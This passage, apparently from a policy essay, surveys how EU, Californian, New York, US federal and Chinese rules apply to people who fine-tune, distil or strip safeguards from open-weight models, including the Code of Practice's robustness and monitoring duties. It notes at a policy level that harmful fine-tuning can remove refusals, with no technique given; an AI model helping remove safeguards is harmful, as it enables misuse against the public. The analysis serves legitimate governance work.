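To qualify for the exemptions, a developer must publish the weights under a license that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model freely, without requiring payment above a certain scale. The clause in GLM-5.3's license that applies above $10 billion might therefore disqualify it. A release can still count as open source if the developer checks users' identities before a download or prohibits uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety.

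The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes one way to comply with the Act for models with systemic risk. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes several commitments that bear on later changes to a model. Anderljung, who co-wrote the paper on downstream developers, also helped lead the drafting of the Code.

Before releasing a model, a company that signs the Code must make its safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as harmful fine-tuning, taking into account how it will distribute the model. It may release the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for later improvements in capability. No known safeguard reliably survives determined retraining. Read strictly, the Code would therefore prevent a company from publishing any model whose risk is acceptable only because it refuses harmful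 requests. But companies define acceptable risk themselves, so the Code's effect depends largely on how closely the Commission's AI Office examines their reasoning.

After release, the company must watch for signs that its assessment no longer holds. The Code suggests methods such as monitoring software repositories and public forums. The company must also tell modifiers how to report serious incidents. If further training, new tools or an incident materially undermines its case that the risk is acceptable, it must update its report to the AI Office. It must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If the company deliberately changes the model itself, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version.

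These commitments go further than most safety frameworks because progress in outside methods can trigger a new assessment. They have two weaknesses for open models. Under the Code, monitoring after release ends when the company stops offering the model, even though downloaded copies still work. Companies are also supposed to withdraw or recall a model if the risk becomes unacceptable, but nobody can do this once the weights are public.

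The Code's security rules also don't require a company to protect a model's weights if a more capable model is already free to download. One strong open release can therefore relax the security duties for every weaker model.

The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so many of the models people now modify are still in that transition period.

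### California: SB 1047 and SB 53

California's legislature tried to address modified models in SB 1047, a 2024 bill. An early draft, which LegiPlex reproduces, required developers to decide before training whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities, taking "posttraining modifications" into account. The draft also distinguished original models from derivatives. Another version required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which alarmed publishers of open weights. The legislature later limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled.

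Under the version of the bill that reached Governor Gavin Newsom, someone who fine-tuned a covered model would take over responsibility as the developer of a new model if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. That compute threshold is about three million times what the example fine-tuning run used. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security about smaller, specialized ones.

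A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law about transparency. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A company therefore can't stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

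This wording is less clear for an outside modifier. If someone spends 10¹⁹ operations fine-tuning a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ to train, the resulting model is above the 10²⁶ threshold. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. The more natural reading is that the modifier's own compute has to meet it, so this person would have no duties. The law doesn't mention distillation, so a student model seems to count only if its own training meets the threshold.

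Developers covered by SB 53 must publish a transparency report before they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Making a model available for others to modify or copy counts as deploying it, so publishing weights is covered. But SB 53 doesn't forbid any release, and its requirement to describe how developers secure model weights applies only to unreleased weights.

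The law's findings acknowledge this gap, stating that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and require more legislation.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature addressed distillation directly in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of over $100 million, and any model distilled from one of those at a computing cost of over $5 million. *California's SB 53*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the bill's standard for harm as narrower than that of California's law, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

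The distillation clause would have covered some student models that California's law leaves out. But the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, so a small company that distilled a leading model would have been exempt. A regulator would also have had to prove that the distillation took place, which accused companies have good reason to hide. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that would bring it closer to SB 53. The June text therefore shows how a state could regulate distilled models, but it is weaker evidence of what New York now requires.

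### Federal policy in the United States

In 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI asked NTIA to study open weights. NTIA's 2024 report recommended that the government not restrict them at that time, but collect evidence about their risks, compare it against set criteria, and be ready to act if the risks grew. This was reasonable when the evidence of added risk was weak, but its value depended on continued monitoring. After Trump rescinded the order, his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to release open models.

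*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no enforceable federal framework for developing or deploying open-weight models as of July 2025. The White House accord and the federal reviews of frontier models came later, but neither was designed for people who download and modify a model.

### China's rules on public services

Chinese companies publish many of the models that people modify, so Chinese law could affect the supply of these models. The main rules, the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, whether the underlying model is open or closed. A Chinese business that fine-tunes a downloaded model and sells access to it therefore has its own legal duties, however little compute it used.

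In that respect, the Chinese rules cover more modifiers than the European or Californian ones. But according to Özcan and colleagues, they focus more on controlling content and protecting intellectual property and users' rights than on testing for unexpected abilities. They also hardly affect someone abroad who removes a Chinese model's safeguards and runs it privately.

### Laws about particular harms

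A law can also prohibit a particular use regardless of compute. In 2026, the EU banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the ban covers anyone who puts a system on the European market to make such content, or without reasonable measures to prevent the system from making it. It also covers deployers who use a system for that purpose. Providers had until December 2, 2026 to comply.

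This suits modified image generators, which people already use to make such material. Anyone who offers such a tool commercially breaks the law, no matter how small the modification. But the Act's general definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so private individuals may fall under national criminal law instead. The UK government proposed to go further in its Crime and Policing Bill, which Williams and colleagues describe as criminalizing AI models optimized to create child sexual abuse material.

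It is harder to write such a ban for hacking or biology, because a general model without refusals has no single purpose.

Companies that sell modified models can also face civil liability. Gomes points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026. The directive treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation from businesses that deploy defective modified models. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it offers little recourse against a hobbyist who uploads a modified model.

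### Anonymous, foreign and very small modifiers

The table shows how the main rules, and the test that Williams and colleagues propose, would apply to the modifiers who are hardest to regulate.

| Rule | Individual making a cheap change | Foreign modifier | Anonymous modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU one-third rule | Almost never covered | Covered above the threshold, if supplying the EU market commercially | Same threshold, but nobody to fine |
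| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Not exempt, but hard to penalize | Nobody to penalize |
| China's Interim Measures | Covered if offering a public service | Covered only if serving mainland China | Hard to reach unless the service is traceable |
| Proposed test of Williams and colleagues | Covered after knowingly altering safeguards | Depends on the country adopting the test | Covered on paper, but unlikely to register |

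The EU has some leverage over foreign companies because they want European customers. However, a foreign developer can clearly exclude the EU from its distribution. If a European business then builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission treats that business as the model's provider. This gives regulators a company they can hold responsible, although a small business may be unable to assess a model it did not train.

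Even a perfect definition of a provider would not help against someone who uploads a model with its safeguards removed under a false name. The website hosting the model is easier to find, but the Commission's guidelines treat the uploader, not the repository, as the provider. Hugging Face therefore does not take on a provider's duties for the files it stores. Williams and colleagues leave open whether such sites need rules of their own.

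A law could require large hosts to act on reports of dangerous modified models and to check new uploads derived from a short list of highly capable models. Hosts would need a workable standard for what to remove, but they would not need to know who modified a model or how much compute the change took. Such a duty could reduce casual use of dangerous modified models, though it would not affect private copies.
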